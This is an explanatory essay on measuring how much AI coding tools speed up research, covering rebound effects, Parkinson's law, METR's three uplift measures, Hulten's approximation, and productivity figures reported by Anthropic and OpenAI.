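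Measuring rebound also requires knowing what the tool would have saved if nobody had changed their behaviour. In the studies of home heating that Sorrell reviewed, improvements generally saved 10 to 50% less energy than engineers had calculated, partly because people chose warmer rooms and partly because of poor installation. In one British programme, thermal cameras showed that a fifth of the cavity wall area had no insulation after the work. Similarly, if a researcher's coding takes 10 hours instead of the expected 5, the extra 5 hours are rebound if the researcher wrote twice as much code, but not if they spent that time correcting the tool's mistakes.

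### What makes the elasticity high or low

The elasticity is high when people have a long list of things they would do if the price were lower. Hill (2026) hypothesises in *Judgement in the Age of Jev* that if AI made it very cheap to check and score work, a firm that used to check a tenth of its transactions could check them all, or assess a proposal against twenty criteria rather than three. Hill says this requires substantial unmet demand, and would fail if the additional checks had little value or if most of the cost lay in preparing the evidence and reviewing the results. Unmet demand is probably plentiful in machine learning, because researchers can nearly always think of another ablation or a finer sweep. It is less clear that the extra checks would be valuable enough, or that preparation and review would be a small enough part of the cost.

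*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) argues that demand for AI computation has no natural limit. In their account, earlier waves of computing levelled off as markets matured and users ran out of attention. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before answering, keep improving with more computation, so developers will put any efficiency gain into longer reasoning and larger deployments. If that is right, demand for experiments that improve such models may also be hard to satisfy. But people will not necessarily pay any price for more computation, even if it still helps. Wiesner and colleagues describe the required investment as exponential, and at some point the next improvement may cost more than it is worth.

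The history of data centres also shows how hard it is to infer an elasticity from growth. Between 2010 and 2018, computation grew by 550% while electricity use grew by about 6%, so energy per unit of computation fell by about 84%. If efficiency had caused all the growth in computation, the rebound would be about 107%. But people would surely have wanted more computing in 2018 than in 2010 even without more efficient machines, so the true rebound was lower by an unknown amount. A laboratory that compares its number of experiments before and after adopting an AI tool has the same problem if it also hired researchers and bought processors in the meantime.

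Competition probably raises the elasticity. If rival laboratories have the same tool, a laboratory that completes only its old list of experiments will fall behind those that do more. Employers' targets also affect it. A researcher whose manager rewards new results has more reason to spend the saved hours on another experiment than one who has only a fixed assignment to finish.

Demand for research can also fall as it is met. In the heating studies, households raised their temperatures less as their rooms approached 21°C because they were already comfortable. A Canadian study found a rebound of 47% among low-income households and 29% among high-income ones, presumably because poorer families had been going without heat. By analogy, a researcher with many promising ideas but no engineers to help would have a larger rebound than one whose team already tests everything that looks worthwhile.

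The elasticity of demand for code is also low when code is a small part of an experiment's cost. Sorrell describes an American field trial in which 98 people received washing machines that used 48% less energy per wash. They washed only 5.6% more clothes. About 80 to 90% of the cost of doing laundry was the value of their own time, and the new machines did not reduce the time they spent.

Coding accounts for a larger share of the time an experiment takes than electricity does of the cost of a wash. In the earlier example with 10 fixed hours, the fourfold tool halved the total time per experiment, and the researcher ran 20 experiments instead of 10, so demand for experiments had an elasticity of 1. The time needed to write a given amount of code fell by three quarters, but the amount of code only doubled, so the elasticity of demand for code was 0.5 and the rebound in coding hours was 33%.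 The rebound in total working hours was 100%, because reading and deciding took up the 10 hours the researcher saved on coding. Anyone who reports a rebound for AI-assisted research therefore has to say whether it refers to coding or to all working hours.

A single value of e cannot describe the response to faster coding when compute is limited, because the response stops abruptly at the limit, which was 15 experiments a week in the earlier example. An estimate made while processors were idle would overstate the response once they were busy.

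### Parkinson's law and task substitution

A researcher who still works 40 hours a week with faster tools may not be running any more experiments. Under Parkinson's law, work expands to fill the time available, so the researcher might still spend 20 hours on the same code when 5 would be enough, using the extra time to tidy files and adjust chart colours. Alternatively, coding may really take only 5 hours and the remaining time may go to reading papers or planning, which is task substitution.

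| Use of the 15 hours | Coding hours | Amount of code, compared with before | Hours on other work | Working week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing early | 5 | 1 | 20 | 25 |
| Writing more code (rebound of 100%) | 20 | 4 | 20 | 40 |
| Parkinson's law | 20 | 1 | 20 | 40 |
| Task substitution | 5 | 1 | 35 | 40 |

Time sheets alone cannot distinguish rebound from Parkinson's law, because the hours are identical and the rebound formula gives 100% in both cases. An observer has to count the work as well. Another test is to shorten the time available. If a deadline took away 15 hours of coding, the Parkinsonian researcher would deliver the same experiments with plainer charts, whereas the researcher with a full rebound would have to drop three quarters of the code. In practice the two can be hard to distinguish, because rewriting a program for the third time may waste an afternoon or may prevent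 a bug later.

Task substitution involves no direct rebound, since the researcher writes no more code than before. It would count as an indirect rebound if the aim was to save working time overall, like the flight that the driver bought with the money saved on petrol. For research, it can be the most valuable response if the researcher previously had no time to choose experiments well.

Whether people spend more or less time on a task when they get faster at it depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one kind of work can replace another. *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026) models a worker who divides their time among several tasks. Greater skill at a task raises the share of time spent on it only if this elasticity is above 1, meaning that more of one task can make up for less of another. If every task has to reach a certain level, the worker gets the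 easy one done and spends the saved time on the others.

Code cannot replace reading an experiment's results, and in the example with 20 experiments, coding falls from two thirds to one third of the time spent on each one. But code can sometimes replace planning. A researcher who used to spend a day working out which four settings were worth testing may now write a script that tests forty. Coding time could then rise, while planning time falls and the processors do more work.

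### When rebound is a loss

In energy policy, rebound counts as a loss because governments promote efficiency to burn less fuel. But the people who use the extra energy usually benefit from it. Sorrell describes a programme that gave free solar-charged lamps to a village in India where people had used kerosene lamps. Daily lighting rose from two hours to four, with a direct rebound of about 50%. The villagers sold the kerosene they saved or used it for cooking, so the programme probably saved no energy. But they had longer and better lighting than before.

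A laboratory may buy a coding tool specifically to run more experiments. A rebound of 100% then means that the researchers spent all the time they saved on the extra work the laboratory wanted, but it does not show whether any of that time was wasted. A low rebound does not prove that the tool was a success either, because the researchers may have run out of ideas.

The analogy with fuel is also imperfect because working hours, unlike coal, can't be saved for later. If researchers have contracts for 40 hours a week, they will spend those hours on something, so the total rebound in working time will be close to 100% almost by definition. The rebound in coding hours is more informative, because researchers can choose how long to code.

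Rebound in research can still be a loss in the ordinary sense. A manager who relied on the fixed-workload calculation to promise results in five weeks instead of eight will miss the date if the team uses the tool to add ablations. The additional work may also be worth very little, as with what METR calls Cadillac tasks, which people do only because AI has made them quick. And it may take up other people's time. A researcher who runs ten more experiments spends time coding them, but colleagues also wait longer for the processors and may have to review the results.

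Energy economists' standard remedy for costs that fall on others is a tax. Sorrell recommends taxing carbon or energy so that heating a room or driving a kilometre does not become cheaper as equipment improves. A laboratory could do something similar by charging each team's budget for processor time. Code that is quick to write would then lead to more experiments only where the researchers thought the results were worth the charge.

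## Three measures of speedup: old tasks, value and new tasks

Amdahl's formula, Gustafson's formula and the rebound percentage are all based on hours. In a May 2026 note, METR also considered the value of the work. The note defines three measures of how much AI has helped someone and shows that, under some simplifying assumptions, they always fall in the same order. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) give the mathematics in a companion paper, *Formal Uplift*.

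By "old tasks", METR means the tasks a person would do on a typical day before AI was available, such as a working day in 2021. "New tasks" are what the person does on a typical day now, including any for which they don't use AI. METR's measures are:

- *Uplift on old tasks*: how many times faster the person can complete the old tasks with AI.
- *Uplift in value*: the value the person produces with AI, divided by the value they produced without it, if they spend their time as well as possible in both cases.
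- *Uplift on new tasks*: how many times longer the new tasks would take without AI.

Let t₀ be the time that each task takes without AI and t₁ the time it takes with AI. Let x₀ be the amount of each task on the old list, x₁ the amount on the new list, and u the value of a list. Adding up over all tasks gives:

**uplift on old tasks = Σ t₀x₀ / Σ t₁x₀**

**uplift in value = u(x₁) / u(x₀)**

**uplift on new tasks = Σ t₀x₁ / Σ t₁x₁**

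Calculating the uplift in value requires a rule for what a week's work is worth. In METR's examples, a software engineer writes documents and code, and the value of the work is √(number of documents × number of code changes). For the researcher in the running example, the same rule makes the value √(code × other work), with both measured in the hours they would have taken at the old speed. Doubling both doubles the value, but adding only code helps less and less, and code without any other work is worth nothing. The best plan under this rule is to spend half the week on each, however fast the coding is. METR chose the rule for illustration, and real research may not follow it.

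Before the tool, the researcher spent 20 hours on coding and 20 on other work, which produced a value of √(20 × 20), or 20. With coding 4 times faster, the same hours produce what used to be 80 hours of code and 20 of other work. The value is now √(80 × 20), or 40, so the uplift in value is 2. As before, the old task list takes 25 hours instead of 40, an uplift of 1.6, and the new list takes 40 hours instead of 100, an uplift of 2.5.

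| Speed of coding | Uplift on old tasks | Uplift in value | Uplift on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 2.24 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 50.5 |

The rows for 2 and 5 are METR's own examples. In the row for 5, a code change that used to take five hours now takes one, while a document still takes an hour. The gains are 67% on old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on new tasks. The choice of measure hardly matters when the speedup is small, but when coding is 100 times faster, the largest overall speedup factor is about 25 times the smallest.

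### Why value falls between the other two

The proof assumes that the researcher chooses the most valuable mix of tasks that the time allows, both before and after AI arrives. It also assumes that doing twice as much of everything on a list produces twice the value.

With AI, the old list takes 25 hours. In a 40-hour week the researcher could do 1.6 times as much of everything on it, which would be worth 1.6 times as much as the old week. If they choose a different mix, it must be worth at least that much, or they would have kept the old mix. So the uplift in value is at least 1.6.

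Without AI, the new list would have taken 100 hours. In 40 hours the researcher could have done 40% of everything on it, producing 40% of the new week's value. They chose other tasks at the time, so the old week must have been worth at least that 40%. The new week is then worth at most 2.5 times the old one. The same reasoning works for any numbers, which gives METR's ordering:

**uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks**

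METR credits this result to the economist A. A. Konüs, who proved it for the cost of living in 1924, and applies it to hours instead of money. Suppose coffee becomes much cheaper and a household starts drinking it every day. Repricing last year's shopping at this year's prices shows a small saving, because the household bought little coffee when it was expensive. Pricing this year's shopping at last year's prices suggests a large saving, because it includes much more coffee. The household's actual gain lies between the two.

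Where the uplift in value falls between the two limits depends on how easily one kind of work can replace another. If code is useful only with a matching amount of other work, the researcher increases both in proportion, and all three uplifts are 1.6. If code can replace other work completely, the researcher codes for all 40 hours. The uplifts in value and on new tasks are then both 4, while the uplift on old tasks is still 1.6. In an earlier draft on the same subject, *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, Cunningham (2026) gives these two extremes as the limits on what a tool can add to a person's output.

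### The connection with Amdahl and Gustafson

METR's note and its companion name neither Amdahl nor Gustafson, but both formulas follow directly from the definitions.

The uplift on old tasks compares two times for the same list, as Amdahl's law does. With b as coding's share of the old working week and g as the speedup in coding:

**uplift on old tasks = 1 / ((1 − b) + b/g)**

The uplift on new tasks, like Gustafson's scaled speedup, compares the present week with the time that the same work would have taken with the old tools. With b′ as coding's share of the present week:

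**uplift on new tasks = (1 − b′) + b′g**

In the running example, b and b′ are both 50% because the square-root rule keeps the researcher's time evenly divided. They can differ widely when people take up a task they hardly did before. Suppose a tool makes a task five times faster and the task takes up 10% of a person's time. Amdahl's formula gives a gain of 8.7% if the 10% describes the week before the tool, while Gustafson's gives 40% if it describes the week with the tool.

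In one of Cunningham's examples, a person spends five minutes a day using ChatGPT for literature reviews that would otherwise take eight hours. This is roughly a hundredfold speedup, and by Gustafson's formula the person does almost 16 hours of work in an eight-hour day. If they had also spent five minutes a day on literature reviews before, their old tasks would now take only about 1% less time. Under a rule like METR's, in which the share of time stays constant, the value rises by about 5%. The person could therefore truthfully say that AI has nearly doubled their work, while a colleague could reply that it has barely changed their productivity.

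Many published figures measure new tasks. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) takes the work that people did with AI agents and divides the estimated time without AI by the estimated time with it. The result is the uplift on new tasks for the AI-assisted part of the day. Randomised trials are harder to classify. In METR's 2025 trials, developers chose their tasks before learning whether they could use AI for them. In a report on a survey of technical workers, METR (2026) suggests that the chosen tasks were probably somewhere between those people would pick given how long tasks take without AI and those they would pick given how long tasks take with it.

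### Doing the same tasks sooner, or reaching the same goal sooner

A researcher who uses a faster tool to finish early may care about the result rather than the tasks that used to lead to it. If so, the best way to get that result may have changed.

Cunningham and Whitfill use an expenditure function from economics, which gives the least time a person needs to reach a given level of value. The next table applies it to the running example. The columns for code and other work are in hours at the old speed.

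| Work | Code | Other work | Value | Hours without AI | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old task list | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 25 |
| Quickest way to the old value with AI | 40 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 20 |
| New task list | 80 | 20 | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Quickest way to the new value without AI | 40 | 40 | 40 | 80 | 50 |

With AI, the researcher can reach the old value in 20 hours by writing twice as much code and doing half as much of everything else. For example, they might replace some careful planning with a script that tests every setting. They reach the goal twice as fast, although they would finish the old tasks only 1.6 times faster. A researcher can therefore exceed Amdahl's figure even with a fixed goal.

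Reaching the new value without AI would have taken 80 hours rather than the 100 needed for the new task list, because a sensible person without the tool would have written less code. Shi's objection to comparing a new machine with an old one that runs a wasteful program applies here too. The expenditure function meets this objection by assuming that the person without AI uses the best method available to them. The saving is a factor of 2 for both goals, the same as the uplift in value. Cunningham and Whitfill prove that these three figures always agree if doing twice as much of everything doubles the value.

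How much the quicker route helps in practice depends on whether code can replace half of the reading, planning and deciding, and whether the laboratory has enough compute for the extra runs.

### Cadillac tasks

The uplift on new tasks exaggerates the gain in value most when people take up tasks they would never have done without AI. Cunningham's earlier draft compares the effect of AI to cutting the price of a Cadillac to that of a Toyota while other car prices stay the same. A Toyota driver who switches gets a car that used to cost far more, but they could have bought a Cadillac before and didn't think it was worth the difference. METR calls a task a "Cadillac task" when a person does it only because AI has made it faster and it is worth much less than the time it would have taken without AI.

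Cunningham and Whitfill explain this with a demand curve, which shows how much of a task a person would do depending on how long it takes. Suppose an ablation used to take 8 hours and now takes 2, and a researcher who used to do two a month now does six. They would have done the third if it had taken up to 7 hours, the fourth up to 6, the fifth up to 4 and the sixth up to 3.

The two original ablations save the researcher 6 hours each, for a total of 12. The third is worth 7 hours of other work and takes 2, so the gain is 5 hours. The gains on the other three are 4, 2 and 1 hours. The total gain is therefore 24 hours, which is the area under the demand curve between the old and new times per ablation. Counting only the original ablations gives 12 hours. Counting all six as if each saved 6 hours overstates the gain at 36, because it treats the sixth ablation, which was barely worth doing,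 as if the researcher had been willing to spend 8 hours on it.

For a Cadillac task, the demand curve is shaped like an L. The person does almost none of the task unless it takes very little time, and then does a lot. Because the old amount is close to zero and the new amount is large, the estimate based on new tasks can exceed the true gain by any factor. METR's survey report gives the example of an academic who spends 10% of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. The uplift on new tasks is 0.9 + 30 × 0.1, or 3.9. If the website is worth only slightly more than what the academic could otherwise have done in that time, the uplift in value is barely above 1.

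Percentage gains in output are even less informative for such tasks. In a comment that Willison (2025) published on his blog, a developer puts the gain from Anthropic's AI system Claude at 15 to 20% for work the developer knows well, and at "Infinity%" for projects that the developer would not otherwise have done. Any amount of work is infinitely more than none, so the second figure is arithmetically correct, but it does not measure what the projects were worth.

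A project that people take up because of AI isn't necessarily a Cadillac task. Suppose a project used to take 500 hours and now takes 50, and a researcher who never did it before now does it. We can infer only that they judged it to be worth less than 500 hours of their other work before, and at least 50 now. After subtracting the 50 hours they still spend, the gain may be anywhere from almost nothing to almost 450 hours.

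A personal app is probably near the bottom of that range. In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill report that one of them began building apps for himself only when the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one in a single attempt. Cursor, an AI code editor, and an earlier Claude model had already made programming faster, but not by enough to interest him. If the earlier tools would have cut the work from 500 hours to 100, an app he still didn't build was worth less than 100 hours to him. They conclude that the value he gained was modest, although months of work had shrunk to minutes.

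A project that narrowly missed selection belongs near the top. Suppose a team ranks its proposals, and a new set of tests for its models, which would have taken 500 hours, ranks just below the last one it has time for. The team values the tests at about 480 hours of its other work, so if AI cuts the time they take to 50 hours, the team gains the equivalent of about 430 hours. The app and the tests would look identical in a record of new tasks, since both are projects that nobody did before and that AI made ten times faster.

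The upper limit also assumes that the researcher could have done the project the old way. If a conference deadline was six weeks away or nobody in the group knew the programming language, we can't infer much about the project's value from the researcher not attempting it. Some of these projects may be worth more than 500 hours.

Identifying which new tasks are Cadillac tasks requires knowing what people would do if tasks took longer than they do with AI but less time than they did without it. Cunningham suggests asking people which tasks they would choose with and without AI, or adding a delay to every task, such as a minute of solving CAPTCHAs, and seeing which tasks they drop. Kwa (2026) mentions people at METR redoing a project's entire statistical analysis for a single check, which a small delay might well have discouraged.

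Cunningham and Whitfill suspect that such tasks are common, and that they partly explain why some workers report feeling two to ten times more productive while economic growth remains modest. But slow adoption and exaggerated self-reports would produce the same pattern.

### When the ordering fails

METR's ordering holds for people who know how much AI speeds up each task and divide their time to produce the most value, but real researchers do neither perfectly.

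Suppose the tool makes coding 4 times faster, as before, but the researcher wrongly believes that it helps with planning and not with code. They spend 36 hours on other work and 4 on coding, which produces code that would have taken 16 hours without AI. All this work would have taken 52 hours without AI, so the uplift on new tasks is only 1.3. The value is √(16 × 36), or 24, an uplift of 1.2. Both are below the uplift on old tasks, which remains 1.6. Mistakes about speed are common enough to matter. In METR's trial of early 2025, developers overestimated the effect of AI on their working time by 40 percentage points on average.

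Suppose the researcher knows exactly what the tool does but enjoys coding with it so much that they spend 36 hours a week on it and 4 on everything else. They produce 144 old hours of code. The value is √(144 × 4) = 24, so the uplift in value is again 1.2, but the uplift on new tasks is now 3.7. An estimate based on the new task list would rise as the researcher's judgement got worse. If the researcher's enjoyment counted as part of the value, the ordering of the three measures would hold again, but a laboratory that wants to know how fast its research is going would leave enjoyment out. A manager who rewards the number of lines written could lead someone who doesn't enjoy coding to spend too much time on it too.

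Time spent learning can also make the uplift in value misleading. A researcher who spends half of this month finding out what AI agents can do may produce less than before, which would put the measured uplift below 1. The time may still be well spent if the next year's work goes faster. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that researchers use each month's time to maximize that month's output.

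The assumption that twice the work has twice the value can fail too. Suppose the laboratory counts new findings, and the easiest ones come first, so that their number rises only with the square root of the amount of good research. The researcher in the running example then produces √2, or about 1.4, times as many findings, which is less than Amdahl's 1.6. But they could still have produced the old number of findings in half the time, so Cunningham and Whitfill's comparison of hours for the same goal stays within METR's limits. Anyone who expects diminishing returns should therefore say whether "twice as productive" means twice the results or the same results in half the time.

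METR also points out that nobody has a natural way of dividing work into tasks. The formulas add up a separate time for each task, which assumes that the time for one doesn't depend on who does the others. One of Owen's interviewees doubted that research can be divided this way, because writing the code helps a researcher understand the results. Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026) quotes the economist Philip Trammell, who argues that learning across tasks should make automating the second half of a job matter much more than automating the first half. If he is right, the speedup on one task while people still do the rest is a poor predictor of what happens when AI does most of the job.

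### Hulten's approximation and the 17% estimate

Most studies cannot observe what people would do at every possible time cost. Economists often use an approximation based on Hulten's theorem, which needs only the share of time that a task took before the improvement and the size of the speedup:

**ln(uplift in value) ≈ b × ln(g)**

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If a researcher spends half their time on code and a tool makes coding four times faster, the right-hand side is 0.5 × 1.39, or 0.69, which corresponds to an uplift of 2. The approximation is exact in this case because the square-root rule keeps time shares constant. Cunningham and Whitfill show that the approximation amounts to assuming that people do 1% more of a task when the time it takes falls by 1%, which is the elasticity of 1 at which the rebound in coding hours was 100%. For the ablations above, the approximation gives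 a gain of 22 hours, close to the true 24.

Hulten's theorem concerns small improvements, for which the assumption makes little difference. In Cunningham's calculations, a tool that makes half of someone's work 10% faster raises output by 4.8 to 5.0% for any elasticity of substitution from 0 to 2. A tool that makes a tenth of the work five times faster raises output by 8.7 to 40% over the same range. The approximation gives 17.5%, and the time share and the speedup aren't enough to tell whether that is too high or too low.

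The best-known use of this method for AI is *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, by Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory of Anthropic (2025). They took 100,000 conversations with Claude and had Claude estimate how long each task had taken and how long a professional would have needed without AI. The estimated time saving averaged about 80%, a fivefold speedup. They then matched the conversations to O*NET, an American database of the tasks in each occupation. They weighted each task by its share of working time, which Claude also estimated, and by the occupation's share of total wages. They assumed no speedup for tasks that did not appear in the conversations.

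Anthropic estimates that current AI would raise annual growth in American labour productivity by 1.8 percentage points if everyone adopted it over ten years. METR restates this as a total gain of around 17%. In METR's summary, people regularly use Claude for about 11% of work, weighted by wages, and multiplying that share by ln(5), or about 1.6, gives roughly 17%.

METR thinks the estimate is probably too high, although its use of shares that describe jobs before AI might suggest that it is too low, as the uplift on old tasks is. The fivefold speedup comes from the specific requests that people brought to Claude, but the calculation applies it to everything under the same O*NET heading. One heading covers preparing reports, memos, letters and other documents. Turning source material into a memo may well go five times faster with Claude, but writing a memo that depends on a week of conversations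 with colleagues probably won't.

Suppose an office worker used to spend 4 of their 40 hours a week on memos. If Claude made every memo five times faster to write, Hulten's approximation would give a gain of about 17.5%. If only a quarter of the old memos were the kind Claude speeds up, the gain would be about 4%. The worker might then write many more memos of that kind and fewer of the others, so that memos still took 4 hours a week. The transcripts would show the same time share and speedup as if Claude had sped up every old memo. METR concludes that, with enough such switching, any speedup in the transcripts is compatible with a very small uplift in value.

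Even without such switching, people are more likely to bring Claude the tasks on which it saves the most time. Tamkin and McCrory acknowledge this, and also that their figures leave out the time people spend checking and correcting the output after the conversation ends. *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, a later report by Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, roughly halved the forecast after counting how often Claude failed at its tasks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*. This correction for reliability would be needed even if people had never changed their tasks. The report also considers different elasticities of substitution, but METR notes that it still assumes a single speedup for everything under an O*NET heading.

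METR's criticism is an argument about what probably happened, and METR has not measured how far people switched to easier memos or shorter translations. Some of Anthropic's choices also push the estimate down, such as counting no gain on tasks missing from its sample. The criticism is most persuasive for work where AI has cut some tasks to almost no time and hardly sped up others. Transcripts can't show how large the error is, because they contain only the tasks people chose to give Claude. To measure it, someone would have to take a list of tasks from before AI and find out how many of them AI speeds up fivefold.

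## How much the research workload has grown

Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported large increases in their own researchers' output. Most of their figures are counts of code, experiments or hours of agent time. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, editing files and running commands. Both companies sell the agents whose effects they are measuring, and outsiders can seldom check the records behind the counts.

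### Work that would not otherwise have happened

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed 200,000 transcripts of employees using Claude Code, its coding agent (*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, 2025). For each kind of task, such as debugging or writing tests, the survey asked how Claude had changed the time people spent and how much they produced. In almost every category, people on average reported spending slightly less time and producing considerably more.

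That looks like a large rebound. If Claude makes debugging much faster and people still spend nearly as long on it, most of the saving has gone into more debugging. But the possible answers ran from "significant decrease" to "significant increase", so there are no percentages to put into the rebound formula. The averages also hide the fact that some people reported spending significantly more time. For some of them this was rebound, because they were testing more thoroughly or persisting with problems they would once have abandoned. Others were fixing Claude's code or working out what it did, which doesn't count as rebound. Anthropic could not tell whether people used the time they saved to do more engineering, review Claude's output or stop work earlier.

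The question about output was also ambiguous. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* gave lines of code, documents and "plots made per unit of time" as examples of output volume. Someone who makes the same ten plots in half the time has doubled their plots per hour, so they could truthfully report a significant increase in output even though their workload hadn't grown.

Anthropic also asked staff directly what percentage of their current work with Claude nobody would have done otherwise. The average was 27%. People answered in bands of 20 percentage points, the lowest being 0 to 20%. If Anthropic averaged the midpoints of the bands, the result could not have been below 10%, even if nobody had done any additional work. Staff used Claude in 59% of their work, so 27% of that is about 16% of everything they did, or a little over six hours in a 40-hour week. This conversion assumes that people were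 thinking of hours, but the question did not specify a unit, so they could have counted tasks or lines of code.

The additional work included scaling up projects, building conveniences such as interactive dashboards, writing documentation and tests, and exploring ideas that would not have been worth the effort by hand. Fixing small annoyances such as badly organised code, which employees called papercuts, accounted for 8.6% of Claude Code tasks. One researcher described running many copies of Claude at once, each trying a different approach to the same problem. The clearest example from research is the pre-training team, which helps to train Claude. Building new features made up 54.6% of the team's Claude Code use, and much of that was running extra experiments. The transcripts show only how Claude's use was divided among tasks, so we can't determine from them how many experiments the team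 added.

This evidence doesn't show how valuable the additional work was. A personal app and a set of model tests that would have narrowly missed selection without Claude would both count towards the 27%, because nobody would have done either otherwise. The other 73% also includes some work that is new this year. An employee who thought a colleague would have done a task next year would have left it out of the 27%, although doing it now adds to this year's workload.

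The respondents were probably keener on Claude than their colleagues. Sixty-eight answered posts on internal message channels, and the other 64 were among 207 people the researchers contacted directly. They also gave their names to their employer, which makes Claude. The survey is old by the standards of the field, since the best models available to them were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.

### Eight times as much merged code

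Anthropic found that its engineers merged 67% more pull requests per day when they adopted Claude Code. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared program, and merging it adds the change to the program. Counting merged pull requests avoids relying on people's impressions.

The later increase is much larger. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The quarterly figures were flat from 2021 to 2024. They began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed more steeply in 2026, when it could work for longer without help. The introduction gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025, but code per engineer was already rising in 2025, so eight times that period's average would be more than eight times the 2024 level.

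It's also unclear who counts as a contributor. Anthropic refers to engineers in the text and to code per person in the chart, but doesn't explain how it counts a researcher or manager who occasionally merges a change. If AI has led many such people to start contributing small amounts, the average per contributor will understate the growth in total code.

Merged code is an especially awkward measure of research. Researchers may never merge a script they write for one ablation and then throw away. Faster coding has probably increased the volume of such scripts most, and a count of merged lines leaves them out. But Claude may also write more lines than a person would for the same job, which raises the count without any additional work. Anthropic itself says that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. METR (2026) also considers code production difficult to translate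 into research productivity.

Even if every line represented real work, the eightfold increase would not be enough to calculate the rebound, which also depends on how much faster coding has become. If coding is eight times faster, engineers who write eight times as much code spend as long on it as before, and the rebound is 100%. If coding is 20 times faster, writing eight times as much code takes 40% of the old hours, and the rebound is 37%.

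In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much they produced with its latest model compared with what they would have produced without AI, counting only the kinds of projects they would have been working on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. This wording excludes projects that exist only because of AI but would still include extra experiments within a project. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. Progress in the models themselves has accelerated by less than either figure. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* summarises a METR investigation of Anthropic that put the recent improvement in capabilities at roughly twice the earlier rate.

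The growth in code extends well beyond Anthropic. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, received about one billion commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025. By mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week, a rate of about 14 billion a year. The amount of useful software being produced has probably not grown 14-fold.

### Experiments and agent time at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter rose through 2026, reaching its highest level in August since tracking began in January 2025. Use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also grew, but OpenAI cautions that its available compute increased significantly over the same period.

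The earlier example of a researcher with a limited share of compute shows why the two causes are hard to separate. With a tool that made coding four times faster, that researcher had time for 20 experiments a week instead of 10, but enough compute for only 15. If the laboratory then bought a third more processors, the researcher could run all 20, a gain of five. Buying the processors before the tool arrived would have added no experiments, because the researcher had no time to code them. The share of the rise from 10 to 20 credited to the processors therefore depends on whether they are counted before or after the tool. OpenAI's experimenters may have benefited from both in the same way.

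A count of experiments also gives a five-minute test the same weight as a week-long training run. If agents make small runs easy to launch, the count can rise quickly while total computation hardly changes.

OpenAI also measures agent time. In mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, whereas before June its agents had logged less time than its people. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so the ratio equals 24.8 agent-hours per human workday, as eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out. Several agents can run at once, and the figure includes the subagents they start. eWeek adds that this does not establish a 3.1-fold gain in productivity. Agent time is an input, like the number of processors at Sandia. Those processors spent nearly all their time on useful work, but nobody has shown that OpenAI's agents do the same.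 Over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention.

OpenAI published a second report in November, subtitled *The jagged frontier*. By October, each researcher was running 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day, 11 times as many as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). The 3.1 figure is per day of human work, so the two can't be compared directly. If researchers work five days in seven, 5.7 per calendar day is about 8 per working day.

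OpenAI also values its researchers' agent use at the prices outside customers pay. The September figures come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, which also reports the October ones.

| Month in 2026 | Median researcher, per day | Researcher at the 90th percentile, per day |
|---|---|---|
| August | more than $600 | more than $7,000 |
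| September | $1,500 | $11,000 |
| October | $2,400 | $23,000 |

Luke Emberson of Epoch AI finds a similar pace in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Dollar values are a weaker measure of volume than running time, because they can rise when researchers switch to a more expensive model. OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

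The agents' work grew in every research category between January and August. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January, and technical help and training-run monitoring have grown notably since then. High-level planning remained a tiny share of what the agents wrote. This suggests that the agents spent most of the additional time carrying out research, while people still make nearly all the high-level choices.

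### A restriction on one class of models

An episode in August 2026 shows how one laboratory used processors that suddenly became available. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on its new model Astra to higher-security environments because it had early evidence that the model might have critical hacking capabilities. Over the following week, the processors it allocated to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, fell by 59.2% for Astra-class models and rose by 17.2% for other models. The increase offset about 85% of the fall.

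These percentages imply that Astra had about a quarter of the processors in question before the restriction and about a tenth afterwards. The total fell by only around 2%. In rebound terms, OpenAI reused 85% of the compute that the restriction might have saved, although the cause was a security rule rather than a better tool.

Researchers had other uses for the processors within days, and OpenAI mentions anecdotal reports to that effect. Some worthwhile experiments had therefore probably been waiting for resources. But some teams may have run their Astra experiments on a different model, and others may have given more processors to runs already under way so that these finished sooner. A laboratory also pays for its processors whether or not it uses them, so even a run of little value is better than none. The allocation figures can't show which of these responses occurred.

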